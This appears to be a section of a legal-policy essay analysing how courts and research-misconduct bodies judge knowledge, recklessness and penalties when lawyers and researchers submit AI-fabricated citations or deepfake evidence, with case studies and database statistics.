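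The asylum seekers won their appeal two weeks later, but the judges ordered both lawyers to explain why they should not face discipline. The lawyers replied that they had honestly assumed the errors were typographical, because their firm banned AI. They now accepted that AI had probably caused the errors, but they still defended the replacement cases. Rounds argued that *Udo* was similar because the court had wanted the statements of the applicant's family considered even though the family had given the wrong name for a hotel. In fact, Udo himself had given the wrong name. The Ninth Circuit called this analysis "either grossly incompetent or knowingly deceptive".

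### From an implausible story to knowledge

California's candour rule requires actual knowledge, and the Ninth Circuit inferred that both lawyers had known since the motion to correct that the errors were not typographical. Its main reason was that no typing or copying error could plausibly turn *Udo*, at volume 32, page 1198, into "Eduardo", at volume 28, page 742. It added that the lawyers' habit of citing cases they had not read made fake citations likely. It also inferred that they had chosen the closest real cases to hide where the fake ones came from.

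Some of these reasons are weaker than others. An implausible explanation is probably false, but the person giving it may not realize it. Neither lawyer had written the legal arguments, so either might have guessed at a typing error without working out how it could have happened. Their habit of not reading cases shows that they took a risk, which suggests recklessness more than knowledge.

The change from "affidavits" to "corroboration" is better evidence. Whoever changed the word had apparently noticed that *Lai* did not fit the sentence. If *Lai* had been the intended case all along, the sentence should have needed no change.

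The same "Eduardo", with the same volume and page, appeared in a brief that Sethi filed in another case. This helps the lawyers a little, because someone may have copied it from one brief to the other, which is close to part of their story. But it doesn't explain where the fake citation first came from, or why they thought it was a garbled version of *Udo*.

The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI to prepare it and, if so, which tool. The judges said the discipline was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. Lesser sanctions might have been enough, they said, if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised for not checking the brief in their motion to correct it.

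### Sethi's challenge

In June 2026, disciplinary lawyers for the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security asked for reciprocal discipline, in which one body adopts a penalty that another has imposed. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended Sethi for the same six months from practice before the Board, the immigration courts and the department. For an immigration lawyer, that was probably a harsher penalty than suspension from one appeal court.

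Sethi argued that there was a substantial dispute about whether he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. He claimed "an infirmity of proof", a phrase from the Board's regulations, and asked for a hearing on it. But under those regulations the Board presumptively follows a federal court's suspension, and it held that he had not rebutted the presumption. It was willing to reconsider the immediate suspension if he obtained relief from the Ninth Circuit. The Board issued the decision in September without publishing it, and made it a precedent on October 1.

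His complaint had some substance, because the Ninth Circuit had inferred what he knew without holding an evidentiary hearing. But he and Rounds had been entitled to a hearing and had waived it by not asking for one. A lawyer who wants to contest a finding of knowledge therefore needs to do so in the first court, because later courts may adopt that finding.

### Explanations that judges could check

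In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the judges could test a lawyer's explanation for fabricated quotations. Heather Hersh was handling the appeal of a colleague whom a trial judge had sanctioned after concluding that he had sued without properly investigating his client's claims. After the Fifth Circuit listed the sixteen fabricated quotations in her reply brief, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe this and asked which versions she meant.

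She named six sources. As Elrod explains, one of them, Google Scholar, has no case summaries that could have contained the quotations. Three others do have summaries, so the judges read them for every case cited in the brief and found none of the false material. The last two were generative AI products, which she had not mentioned in her first response.

The brief also misstated facts about the lawsuit itself, errors that no summary of an older case could have caused. It said the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, when it had, and it quoted words that did not appear in the other side's brief.

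Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and said she had used it just to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe that either. Elrod described her conduct as misleading and evasive but did not separately find that she knew each answer was false. Elrod accepted that Hersh had first learned of the errors from the court, so the dishonesty began after the filing. The judges fined Hersh $2,500 and said they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. They had already cancelled the sanctions against her colleague, so her side won, as the side that cited fake authorities also did in *LNU*.

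Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, represented a security company that was suing the city. The city's lawyers told a federal court that four of the cases in her brief did not exist. The court ordered her to produce them or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages and said they contained every case in the brief, but the four were not there.

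At a contempt hearing, she at first refused to admit that the four cases did not exist. She offered three others instead, which had slightly different names or came from different years or courts. When the judge asked whether she had used AI, she said yes, and then acknowledged that she could not find the four cases. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500.

The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on November 24, 2026, but it is unclear how much the fake cases contributed. The complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, mostly to a couple who had won a malpractice claim against her over a roof dispute. In the AI matter, the disciplinary board found that she had knowingly disobeyed an obligation imposed by a court. That is easier to prove than knowledge that a case is fake, because the court had told her exactly what to do. By March 2026 she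 had not paid any of the $7,500 or sent the state court a required copy of the federal order.

In an Ontario case, the lawyer confessed, so no one had to infer that her falsehood was deliberate. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) reports that Mary Hyun-Sook Lee filed a legal argument in an estate case that contained only non-existent or irrelevant case law from an AI tool. She told the court that she had not used ChatGPT, but later admitted that she had lied. She said she did so out of fear of the consequences and "sheer embarrassment" at having to admit that the mistake was hers alone.

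In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000 to her regulator. The order covers both the filing and the lie. The tribunal gave no reasons at the time. Tom Macintosh Zheng, co-founder of Courtready.ca, warned against concluding that misusing AI alone leads to a six-month suspension. The court that heard Lee's confession had separately referred her to the province's attorney general for criminal contempt proceedings.

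The other lawyers may have had the same motive that Lee described. Someone who is frightened and ashamed may deny using AI without working out whether the lie helps. The Ninth Circuit wrote that there is "no upside" to such a denial, because a lawyer who files a fake case breaks the same rules whether or not software invented it.

### The two possibilities in *Ayinde*

Sarah Forey, the trainee barrister in *Ayinde*, gave several accounts of her five invented cases. In April 2025 she told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list summarising them, and had "dragged and dropped" one of the five from the list. He replied that nobody could have photocopied or summarised a case that does not exist.

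In a witness statement for the High Court of Justice, she now said that she had never kept paper copies and did not think she had told Ritchie otherwise. She denied using AI for research. On the evening before the hearing, she filed another statement, saying she might have used AI-written summaries from an internet search without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases, which she said she had deleted less than three weeks after Ritchie's hearing, on the advice of a senior member of her chambers.

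The court saw two possible scenarios. Either Forey had deliberately put fake citations in her work, or she had used AI and lied when she denied it in a statement she had formally declared to be true. Both would be contempt, so the judges did not have to decide which had happened. The original falsehood would be deliberate only in the first scenario.

This reasoning works only if there is no third scenario, and Forey hinted at one in her last statement. If a search engine had shown her an AI summary and she hadn't recognised it, her denial was false but honest. The judges noted that her lawyers had not directly argued this and had offered no evidence for it. That answer was probably good enough at this stage, when the only question was whether she might have committed contempt. It might not have been good enough in contempt proceedings, where the court would have to be sure.

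The judges decided not to start those proceedings. They thought some of the facts would be hard to settle in the summary procedure for contempt, and that a case against Forey alone could not cover how others had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior, in difficult circumstances at home and at work, and already facing public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. Their main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and they said their leniency was not a precedent.

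Ritchie had found that Forey "intentionally" included the cases in the original filing, "not caring whether they existed or not". The second phrase describes recklessness. The word "intentionally" is consistent with that, because she could intend to include a case without knowing it was fake.

Proving that people knew something was false also depends on how much they say. In *Olsen*, the two litigants may have known that their case summary was fake, but the judge noted that nobody could compel them to reveal who had supplied it. Forey had given an oral explanation and two witness statements, so the court had many more statements that it could disbelieve.

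### A planned deception

In the lawyers' cases above, nobody appears to have asked the software to invent anything. *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case that Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes as a housing dispute, was different. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked the court in March 2025 to decide the case in their favour without a trial. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), their evidence included two videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to testify.

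Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared the two suspect videos with another exhibit, which seemed to show the real Haas. In the suspect videos, the woman spoke in a monotone, her mouth did not match her words and the footage looped. She found that both were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a real person. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin think this was one of the first times a court had detected a deepfake submitted as genuine evidence.

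Other exhibits looked false too. One was a black-and-white doorbell-camera picture with a man added in colour. Two were group chats, supposedly from Instagram and Zoom, that seemed to show the same app.

Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. According to her account, which Berman quotes, Maridol Mendones accepted that the videos involved AI but blamed Haas for supplying the testimonial. Kolakowski did not believe Mendones because the metadata for one of the videos listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device, and that phone is too old to run Apple's AI features.

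That is a weak argument by itself, because people can make deepfakes without Apple's software, and Kolakowski suspected that someone had edited the metadata. False metadata would show that someone had disguised the video's origin, but not whether it was Mendones or Haas. The range of fakes is more persuasive. Haas might have supplied a false video of herself, but that would not explain an altered photograph and two doctored chats. Mendones had also said at an earlier hearing that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

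A deepfake is much better evidence of intent than a fake citation. A chatbot can invent a case when a lawyer sincerely asks for a real one, but a fake video of a particular woman giving helpful testimony was almost certainly made on purpose. A court would still have to decide whether the person who submitted the video knew it was fake.

Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence and dismissed their case permanently. They had contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing in September 2025, so she confirmed it. She considered excluding only the exhibits she could identify as fake, but feared she would miss others. She decided not to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she called "too severe and not sufficiently remedial".

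### Whether confused people may be found to have lied

People also give bad explanations because they are confused. A lawyer who has just learned that his brief cites imaginary cases may say the first thing that comes to mind. Forey's lawyers said she had been "blindsided" at her first hearing. Judges who have read about dozens of hallucinated citations may also find an explanation absurd even though it seemed reasonable to the person giving it.

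How much this matters depends on how often honest people give bad explanations. Suppose that 100 lawyers have signed briefs with fake citations that someone else drafted. Thirty realise that AI was responsible and 70 do not. If half of the 30 and a tenth of the 70 blame typing errors, 22 lawyers give that explanation, and 15 of them (68%) are lying. If a fifth of the 70 blame typing errors instead, the proportion who are lying falls to 52%.

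Further evidence can change this figure a lot. If the liars are five times as likely as the honest lawyers to reword a sentence to suit a replacement case, as happened in Sethi's motion, the 68% rises to about 91%. That would be convincing if a court only had to decide what was more likely than not, but much less so in an English contempt case, where the judge has to be sure.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a confused lawyer can say he is confused, because candour "requires admissions of uncertainty". Rounds could have said that he didn't know whether anyone had used AI.

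This is a good answer for the three denials. It works less well for what Rounds told the judges just before them, that he was "not sure" and that it looked like a copying error. He admitted uncertainty, but the court still treated the statement as part of a false explanation. The court may have been right, if Rounds already knew that copying was not the cause. But that conclusion depends entirely on the inference from implausibility, so admitting uncertainty would not protect an honest lawyer who then guessed badly.

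The same principle might have supported a safer finding in Sethi's case. His motion stated as fact that the errors were typographical, but by his own account he had only assumed this. He therefore overstated what he knew, even if he sincerely believed the explanation. The court went further and found that he knew it was false, which is harder to prove, and he later attacked that finding. Overstating an honest guess is less culpable than telling a lie like Lee's, although a court could describe both as knowingly false.

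Still, confusion is a weak excuse for the *LNU* lawyers. Rounds had found the fake cases himself while preparing for the hearing, so he and Sethi had time to look at the replacement cases and ask whoever drafted the brief where the original ones had come from.

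## What penalties follow, and how consistent they are

After a court has decided that a lawyer was careless, reckless or dishonest, it still has to choose a penalty, and most rules leave that choice wide open. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice listed an English court's options, which run from public admonition through costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator, up to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It named seven factors that are likely to matter:

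- the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards
- how the false material came to be before the court
- whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation
- any steps taken to limit the damage
- the time and money that other parties spent, and the court's own resources
- the effect on the underlying case
- the need to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost

The court's list of factors does not include mental state. What the lawyer knew is presumably considered under how the false material came to be included, but most of the other factors concern consequences or later behaviour. The court gave no weights, so two judges could apply the list to the same facts and reach different penalties. It did set a rough minimum by saying that admonishment alone is unlikely to be enough except in exceptional circumstances.

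The American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, which the Michigan Supreme Court adopted in 2000, grade penalties by mental state. They guide professional discipline, not the fines that judges impose during a lawsuit. For false statements to a court, they suggest the starting points below, which aggravating or mitigating circumstances can change.

| Starting penalty | Mental state | Actual or potential harm |
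| --- | --- | --- |
| Disbarment | Intent to deceive the court | Serious injury to a party, or a significant effect on the case |
| Suspension, generally for at least six months | Knowledge that the statement is false, and no attempt to correct it | Some injury to a party, or some adverse effect on the case |
| Public reprimand | Negligence about whether the statement is false | Some injury to a party, or some adverse effect on the case |
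| Private admonition | An isolated instance of neglect | Little or none |

The standards have no separate category for recklessness. They define negligence as failing "to heed a substantial risk", which covers lawyers who noticed the risk as well as those who did not. A lawyer who suspects that a chatbot has invented his cases and files them anyway therefore starts at a reprimand, like one who never thought about it, unless the tribunal treats him as wilfully blind. This is a serious gap for falsehoods made with AI, because so many of the disputed cases lie between carelessness and knowledge. The standards work better for lies told afterwards. For instance, the six-month suspensions in *LNU* roughly match what the standards suggest for a knowing falsehood.

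### The chart in *Cassata*

In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), Justice Linda Kevins of the New York Supreme Court in Suffolk County, a trial court, compared the case before her with about 40 earlier ones. The plaintiffs had sued an architect after a half-built house on Long Island collapsed. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, a lawyer on the architect's side who had joined the bar about a year earlier, filed a brief that cited two non-existent cases. She had copied much of it from a brief in an unrelated lawsuit, where the judge had already condemned the fake cases.

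Kiousenterlis said she had found the old brief on Westlaw, a legal database, and had not used AI. Kevins thought it more likely that Kiousenterlis had trusted an AI tool, and considered that "maybe even slightly less offensive" than copying a stranger's brief without checking it.

Kevins found no intent to deceive but several breaches of professional rules, including the duty of candour. She fined Kiousenterlis and her supervisor $1,000 each, ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal fees, and struck out the brief, but referred nobody for discipline. She took her three main factors, none of which is a mental state, from *Mattox*, the Oklahoma case: whether a person had checked the citations, whether the lawyers had promptly admitted and corrected the errors, and whether supervisors and the firm had adequate safeguards.

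Her chart of earlier cases records bad faith in seven. Three of these led to fines of only $1,000, and a fourth to a fine of $1,500. The fine in *Noland* was $10,000, even though the lawyer had not known of the risk. All three $1,000 fines came from federal courts in New York, where judges must find bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative, so a finding of bad faith there may not reliably indicate how bad the conduct was.

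Candour predicts the penalties better, at least for professional discipline. In six of the eight cases where the chart describes the lawyer as not candid, the judge referred the lawyer to a disciplinary body or ordered the lawyer to report to one. Judges did so in only two of the seven cases where the chart credits the lawyer with a prompt admission. These numbers are small, and they come from a chart that Kevins and a colleague made for training lawyers, not from a random sample. The descriptions may also partly reflect the penalties, because a judge who has decided to punish a lawyer heavily has a reason to describe that lawyer as evasive.

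Fines vary even within one state. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the appeal court covering Suffolk County fined another lawyer, Michael Sanders, $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over an AI-assisted brief with non-existent citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* attributes such differences to how many fabrications there were, whether the lawyer persisted after a warning, corrected the errors promptly or showed remorse, and how the fabrications affected the case in practice.

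### *Farris* and *Dec*

Two federal appeal courts decided similar cases four days apart in 2026, with very different results. In the Seventh Circuit's *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer for a Polish immigrant had cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. She could not explain them at the hearing and denied using AI. She wrote afterwards that she was "way too technologically challenged" to try it and had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. She apologised and took responsibility. The judges admonished her in their published opinion and imposed no other penalty.

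In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man whose sentence had been increased because of his leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious when they saw that Howe's main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", after an AI product on Westlaw. His sources were all real, but three of the quotations were not in them, and he had misdescribed two decisions. The brief said one of those decisions had reversed a sentence increase, when it had upheld it.

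Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking its citations. He said nobody had disciplined him in a 40-year career. The judges removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, asked the court's chief judge to consider disciplining him, and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association.

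Both lawyers seem to have been negligent, or at most reckless, so mental state does not explain the difference. The Seventh Circuit was satisfied that the lawyer before it had not made the errors knowingly or intentionally. The Sixth Circuit made no comparable finding about Howe, but nothing in its account suggests that he knew the quotations were false.

Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, points out that the *Dec* brief contained fewer errors, but the difference was small. The *Dec* brief had two invented cases and one false quotation, while Howe's main brief had three false quotations and two misdescribed decisions. Howe repeated two of the quotations in his reply.

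Howe's candour should have counted in his favour. He answered the court's questions on time and admitted what he had done, which the Sixth Circuit said it appreciated. The lawyer in *Dec*, by contrast, never identified the source of her errors. The Seventh Circuit found her denial of AI use plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported an undisputed point about the standard of review. That seems generous, since chatbots can invent cases for undisputed points too.

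The effect of the errors is a better explanation. The false citations in *Dec* hardly mattered, because a statute barred the courts from reviewing the immigration decision. Howe's errors concerned the sentence increase that his client was appealing. The Sixth Circuit also stressed the time its investigation had taken, the delay to a criminal appeal and the use of public money to pay for Howe's work. Citing the delay is slightly circular, because part of it came from the court's own decision to replace him and order new briefs.

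Other Seventh Circuit decisions suggest that the two courts are not so far apart. Two weeks after *Dec*, in another criminal appeal, *United States v. Andrews*, the Seventh Circuit removed a lawyer from its list for publicly funded appointments after the lawyer falsely certified that an appendix was complete, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Seventh Circuit Update*. The summary does not mention AI. Municipal Minute (2026) describes a later immigration case in which the Seventh Circuit fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing an AI-written brief that he had not reviewed. The brief misrepresented testimony and an immigration judge's findings, which is more serious than a bad citation for the standard of review.

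Still, a lawyer who read only *Farris* and *Dec* might conclude that not knowing where an error came from is safer. Under the approach in *Ayinde*, the lawyer in *Dec* would probably have been referred to her regulator. Lower courts have noticed the milder approach. *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in May an Indiana federal judge rejected a recommended $7,500 sanction and imposed $2,000 instead, citing recent Seventh Circuit guidance.

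### What the databases count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the list had 2,184 entries on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill downloaded the list two days later and counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer.

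Only 158 of those 587 entries (27%) listed a sum of more than $1, counting both fines and awards of legal fees. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38 in *Couvrette*, the dispute over an Oregon winery. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries, so at least 313 of the 587 had neither a sum above $1 nor a professional sanction. Many entries are only warnings or orders to explain.

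Judges also invent their own penalties. In Charlotin's entries for January 2026, one US judge made a lawyer's staff read the transcript of the hearing where the problem came up, and another told a lawyer to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. An Israeli court denied the winning side its legal costs.

Charlotin's table has columns for the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of error and the outcome, but none for mental state, though he sometimes mentions it in his notes. In *Gharavi v. Google*, for example, a California federal judge denied sanctions over a citation to a non-existent case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law and had not acted recklessly or in bad faith. To find out whether reckless lawyers receive heavier penalties than negligent ones, someone would have to read the orders one by one.

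The total also varies by database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database in early June 2026. The legal database Lexis had attached hallucination warnings to 889 cases, and Westlaw to 797. All three figures leave out errors that nobody caught or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached its hundredth entry in October 2026. Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. He provisionally classes 64% of the entries as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI, acted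 dishonestly or committed misconduct.

### Which lawyers are caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the lawyers in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She left out people without lawyers and looked up each lawyer's firm. Of the 129 firms or government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone, 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

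These figures do not show that lawyers in small firms check their work less carefully. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so the figures would need to be compared with those practices' share of court filings, which she did not measure. Large firms may also find more errors before filing, or correct them before a judge writes about them. She did not classify the lawyers by mental state, though she says that in many cases they had not understood that AI tools can be wrong.

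Her findings matter for how fair the penalties are. A $3,000 fine is trivial for a firm of 1,000 lawyers but may hurt someone practising alone. Judges who give credit for policies and training, as *Mattox* recommends, will also tend to favour firms that can afford a compliance department.

### Whether the penalties are too harsh

Artigliere and Hamilton think some judges have gone too far. Their main example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, where three Butler Snow lawyers had to circulate the order against them. They compare it with *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy case from the same month in which a lawyer also cited non-existent authorities from an AI tool. That court imposed a $5,500 fine and ordered the lawyer and a senior partner to attend training.

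They also cite the refiled brief in *Lacey*. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, made the two law firms pay about $31,000 but did not penalise or name the individual lawyers. He thought their apologies were sincere and saw no justice in "piling on them". Artigliere and Hamilton quote another federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez, who jokes that lawyers "have been hallucinating well before AI" and thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted.

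As a remedy, they propose that judges rate each case low, medium or high on four things: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, the lawyer's candour and correction of the error, and the need for deterrence. More high ratings would bring more severe penalties. Removal from a case and referral to the bar would generally require a high overall rating. Howe's penalties in *Farris* would be hard to justify on this scale because he was candid and had no record of misconduct, although the harm to a criminal appeal might be rated high.

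The scheme would make judges give separate reasons for each lawyer, but it would not make penalties uniform, because judges could still disagree about whether harm was medium or high. Culpability is also only one of its four considerations, so a deliberate lie that did no damage could receive a lighter penalty than a careless mistake that did a lot of damage.

The critics' best point is that the harm is often small. The law in the *Johnson* motions was sound apart from the citations, and Butler Snow's review of some 2,400 citations in other filings found no more fabrications. The most famous invented case, "Varghese", has not contaminated the law, as some feared such cases would. Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried its full text, with working links, because Castel had attached it to his opinion in *Mata*. Three years later, UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited it, as an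 example of a fake. But "Varghese" was notorious, and an invented case that nobody has exposed could do more damage.

Judges who impose heavy penalties also count the time lost by the court and the other side as a harm. Even a full apology does not give back that time, according to a passage from *Johnson* that the New York Supreme Court, Suffolk County, quotes at second hand. Manasco also thought fines were not deterring anyone, and that nothing milder than her order would.

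### Whether the penalties deter

Some arithmetic supports her view of fines. In the earlier example of a brief with 30 citations, checking cost $750, and an unchecked brief had a 45% chance of containing an error. Suppose that every brief with an error led to a court decision, and that lawyers then had to pay 27% of the time, as in Charlotin's database. At the median payment of $3,000, the expected cost of not checking would be about $365, roughly half the cost of checking. A few very large awards probably make the average payment higher than the median, which would raise the expected cost, but many errors never reach a judge, which would lower it.

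If the penalties deter anyone, they probably do so through publicity, lost clients and the threat to a lawyer's licence, which is an argument for orders like Manasco's. But severe penalties for lawyers who confess could make others less willing to confess, and Artigliere and Hamilton worry that severe penalties will discourage lawyers from using valuable tools.

Courts could instead make detection more certain. The Seventh Circuit notes that lawyers can now submit entire briefs to Westlaw or Lexis for citation checking. If courts ran the same check on every brief the day it arrived, a small fine might deter more than a ruinous one that hardly anyone expects to pay. The checks would mostly catch invented cases, since software is much worse at detecting real cases that are misdescribed.

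Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October 12. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 460, more than double the year before. Pfefferkorn doubts that warnings work, noting that dozens of cases followed the American Bar Association's formal opinion on AI in July 2024. She suggests requiring every lawyer in every case to declare that they understand the risk, but expects some to sign and then file fake citations anyway.

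The number of recorded cases could rise even if penalties were working, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. If AI-assisted filings had increased tenfold and the proportion with errors had halved, there would still be five times as many bad filings. The database cannot be used to separate these effects because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

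A better test would check every citation in random samples of briefs from one court before and after a well-publicised penalty. Comparing the change with that in a similar court that had imposed no such penalty would help separate the penalty's effect from that of better software. Researchers would also have to read the cited cases to catch the errors that lawyers and judges miss.

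## Fabricated references in research papers

Researchers use the same AI tools as lawyers, and some have put invented references into journal articles and grant applications. Their cases are a useful comparison because the main US rule on research misconduct explicitly requires that a researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so negligence is not enough.

### The federal rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current version of the rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, in 2024. It is part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule covers biomedical and behavioural research that the US Public Health Service supports, including work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It took effect on January 1, 2025, and has applied to all institutions since January 1, 2026.

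Under the rule, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not honest error. A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher departed significantly from the field's accepted practices, and the institution must prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

The previous version, from 2005, used the same three mental states without defining them. *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), from the HHS Office of Research Integrity, sets out the new definitions. Acting intentionally means acting "with the aim of carrying out the act", and acting knowingly means doing so "with awareness of the act". Acting recklessly means proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

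The definition of "knowingly" is unclear when applied to AI. A researcher who pastes in a chatbot's reference knows they pasted it but may not know it is fake. If "the act" means the pasting, nearly everyone who does this acts knowingly. But "the act" presumably means the fabrication, since the rule applies "knowingly" to committing "the misconduct".

HHS first proposed to define recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Foley. That wording could have covered someone who knew the risk but checked badly. The final wording probably doesn't, because it requires indifference, and a person who checks badly is not indifferent. ORI adds that showing a researcher should have taken more care is not enough, unless the researcher knew of a risk "under the particular circumstances". This suggests that having heard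 that chatbots invent things would not always be enough to make a researcher reckless, although ORI does not discuss chatbots there.

ORI also treats the mental states as exclusive, not ranked as in the *Model Penal Code*, so an institution that finds recklessness cannot also find knowledge. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 40% chance that a researcher knew a reference was fake, a 35% chance that he was reckless and a 25% chance that he made an honest mistake. The committee is 75% sure that he was at least reckless, but neither knowledge nor recklessness alone is more likely than not. A strict reading of ORI's approach could leave it unable to make a finding.

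### Whether a reference is data

An invented reference has to count as fabrication before anyone's mental state matters, and US officials have given different impressions of whether it does. In May, NIH (2026) published reminders, written with ORI staff, listing situations that might be misconduct. One was presenting non-existent AI-generated references "overtly as real", which "could constitute data fabrication".

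ORI issued separate guidance on generative AI on August 14. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, ORI explained that fabrication under the rule concerns data or results, so an invented citation may fall outside it, except in work where the references are themselves the data, such as a literature review. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises the guidance the same way and warns that fake references may still break journal or funder policies.

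The two statements are compatible because NIH wrote only that such references "could" be fabrication. But a researcher who read only the May reminders would probably expect a fake reference in an introduction to count as fabrication, though under the August guidance it may well not.

The exclusion applies regardless of the researcher's mental state. If a background reference is not data, then inventing one on purpose is not fabrication of data. A researcher who asked a chatbot to make up a supportive study for his introduction might therefore avoid a federal finding of misconduct, even though one who recklessly let a fake study into a systematic review might face one.

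### Two Danish decisions

Danish law also requires fabrication to involve data, but the Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) reads "data" broadly. Its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), describes two cases about AI-generated references that it decided in 2025. In both, the board held that using invented references without disclosing them is fabrication. Fabrication is misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

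In the first case, 20 partners submitted a grant application with eight invented references in the introduction, which an outside consultancy was responsible for writing. The accused researchers had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their own guidelines required, but had missed the fakes. The Board cleared them, mainly because the references were in the introduction and because of how the partners had divided the work.

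The second concerned Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, who had submitted a manuscript to a journal. The manuscript's introduction contained ten invented passages with references. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* (2026) reports that one supposed author was called John Doe. The journal's editor noticed the errors and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. In May 2025 the Board found that he had been at least grossly negligent and had committed misconduct.

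The words "at least" avoid the problem with ORI's exclusive categories, because the Board did not have to decide whether Bonde knew the references were fake. He probably didn't, since someone trying to deceive an editor would be unlikely to choose the name John Doe. But the name is good evidence that Bonde had not read his own introduction carefully.

Bonde accepts that he made a mistake but denies that it was misconduct. The Board refused to reopen the case in November 2025, and he has since asked again. University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026) sets out his lawyer's arguments, which rely on a legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a Copenhagen law professor. Nielsen thinks "data" means the material under study, such as measurements or historical sources, which is close to ORI's position. Thomas Riis, another Copenhagen law professor, disagrees,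 pointing out that the documents prepared for the Danish act call for a broad reading of the word.

The lawyer also argues that the Board should have considered Bonde's condition at the time, which a doctor and a psychologist had documented. The Board generally gives no weight to personal pressure and stress. That is defensible if the test is purely objective, but it seems too strict if the question is how badly a particular person failed. The Board did take account of one personal circumstance that counted against Bonde, his experience as a researcher.

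Bonde's best argument may be about harm. The Board reasoned that an introduction influences the design of the research, but his manuscript was an English adaptation of an article he had already published in Danish, so its introduction can hardly have done so. In December 2025 the Board cleared a researcher whose doctoral thesis had 38 plagiarised passages, partly because most of them were in a background chapter.

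The US rule would probably give a different result for the same manuscript. The references were background, and an institution would have to prove that Bonde knew of the risk and was indifferent to it.

### The Norwegian appeal

Norway's law also requires intention or gross negligence. In *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026), Granskingsutvalget, the national committee on research misconduct, decided an appeal by a doctoral candidate whose two articles contained six references to works that do not exist. A college had raised concerns about one article. The candidate's own library then found more fabricated references in it and another in the second article.

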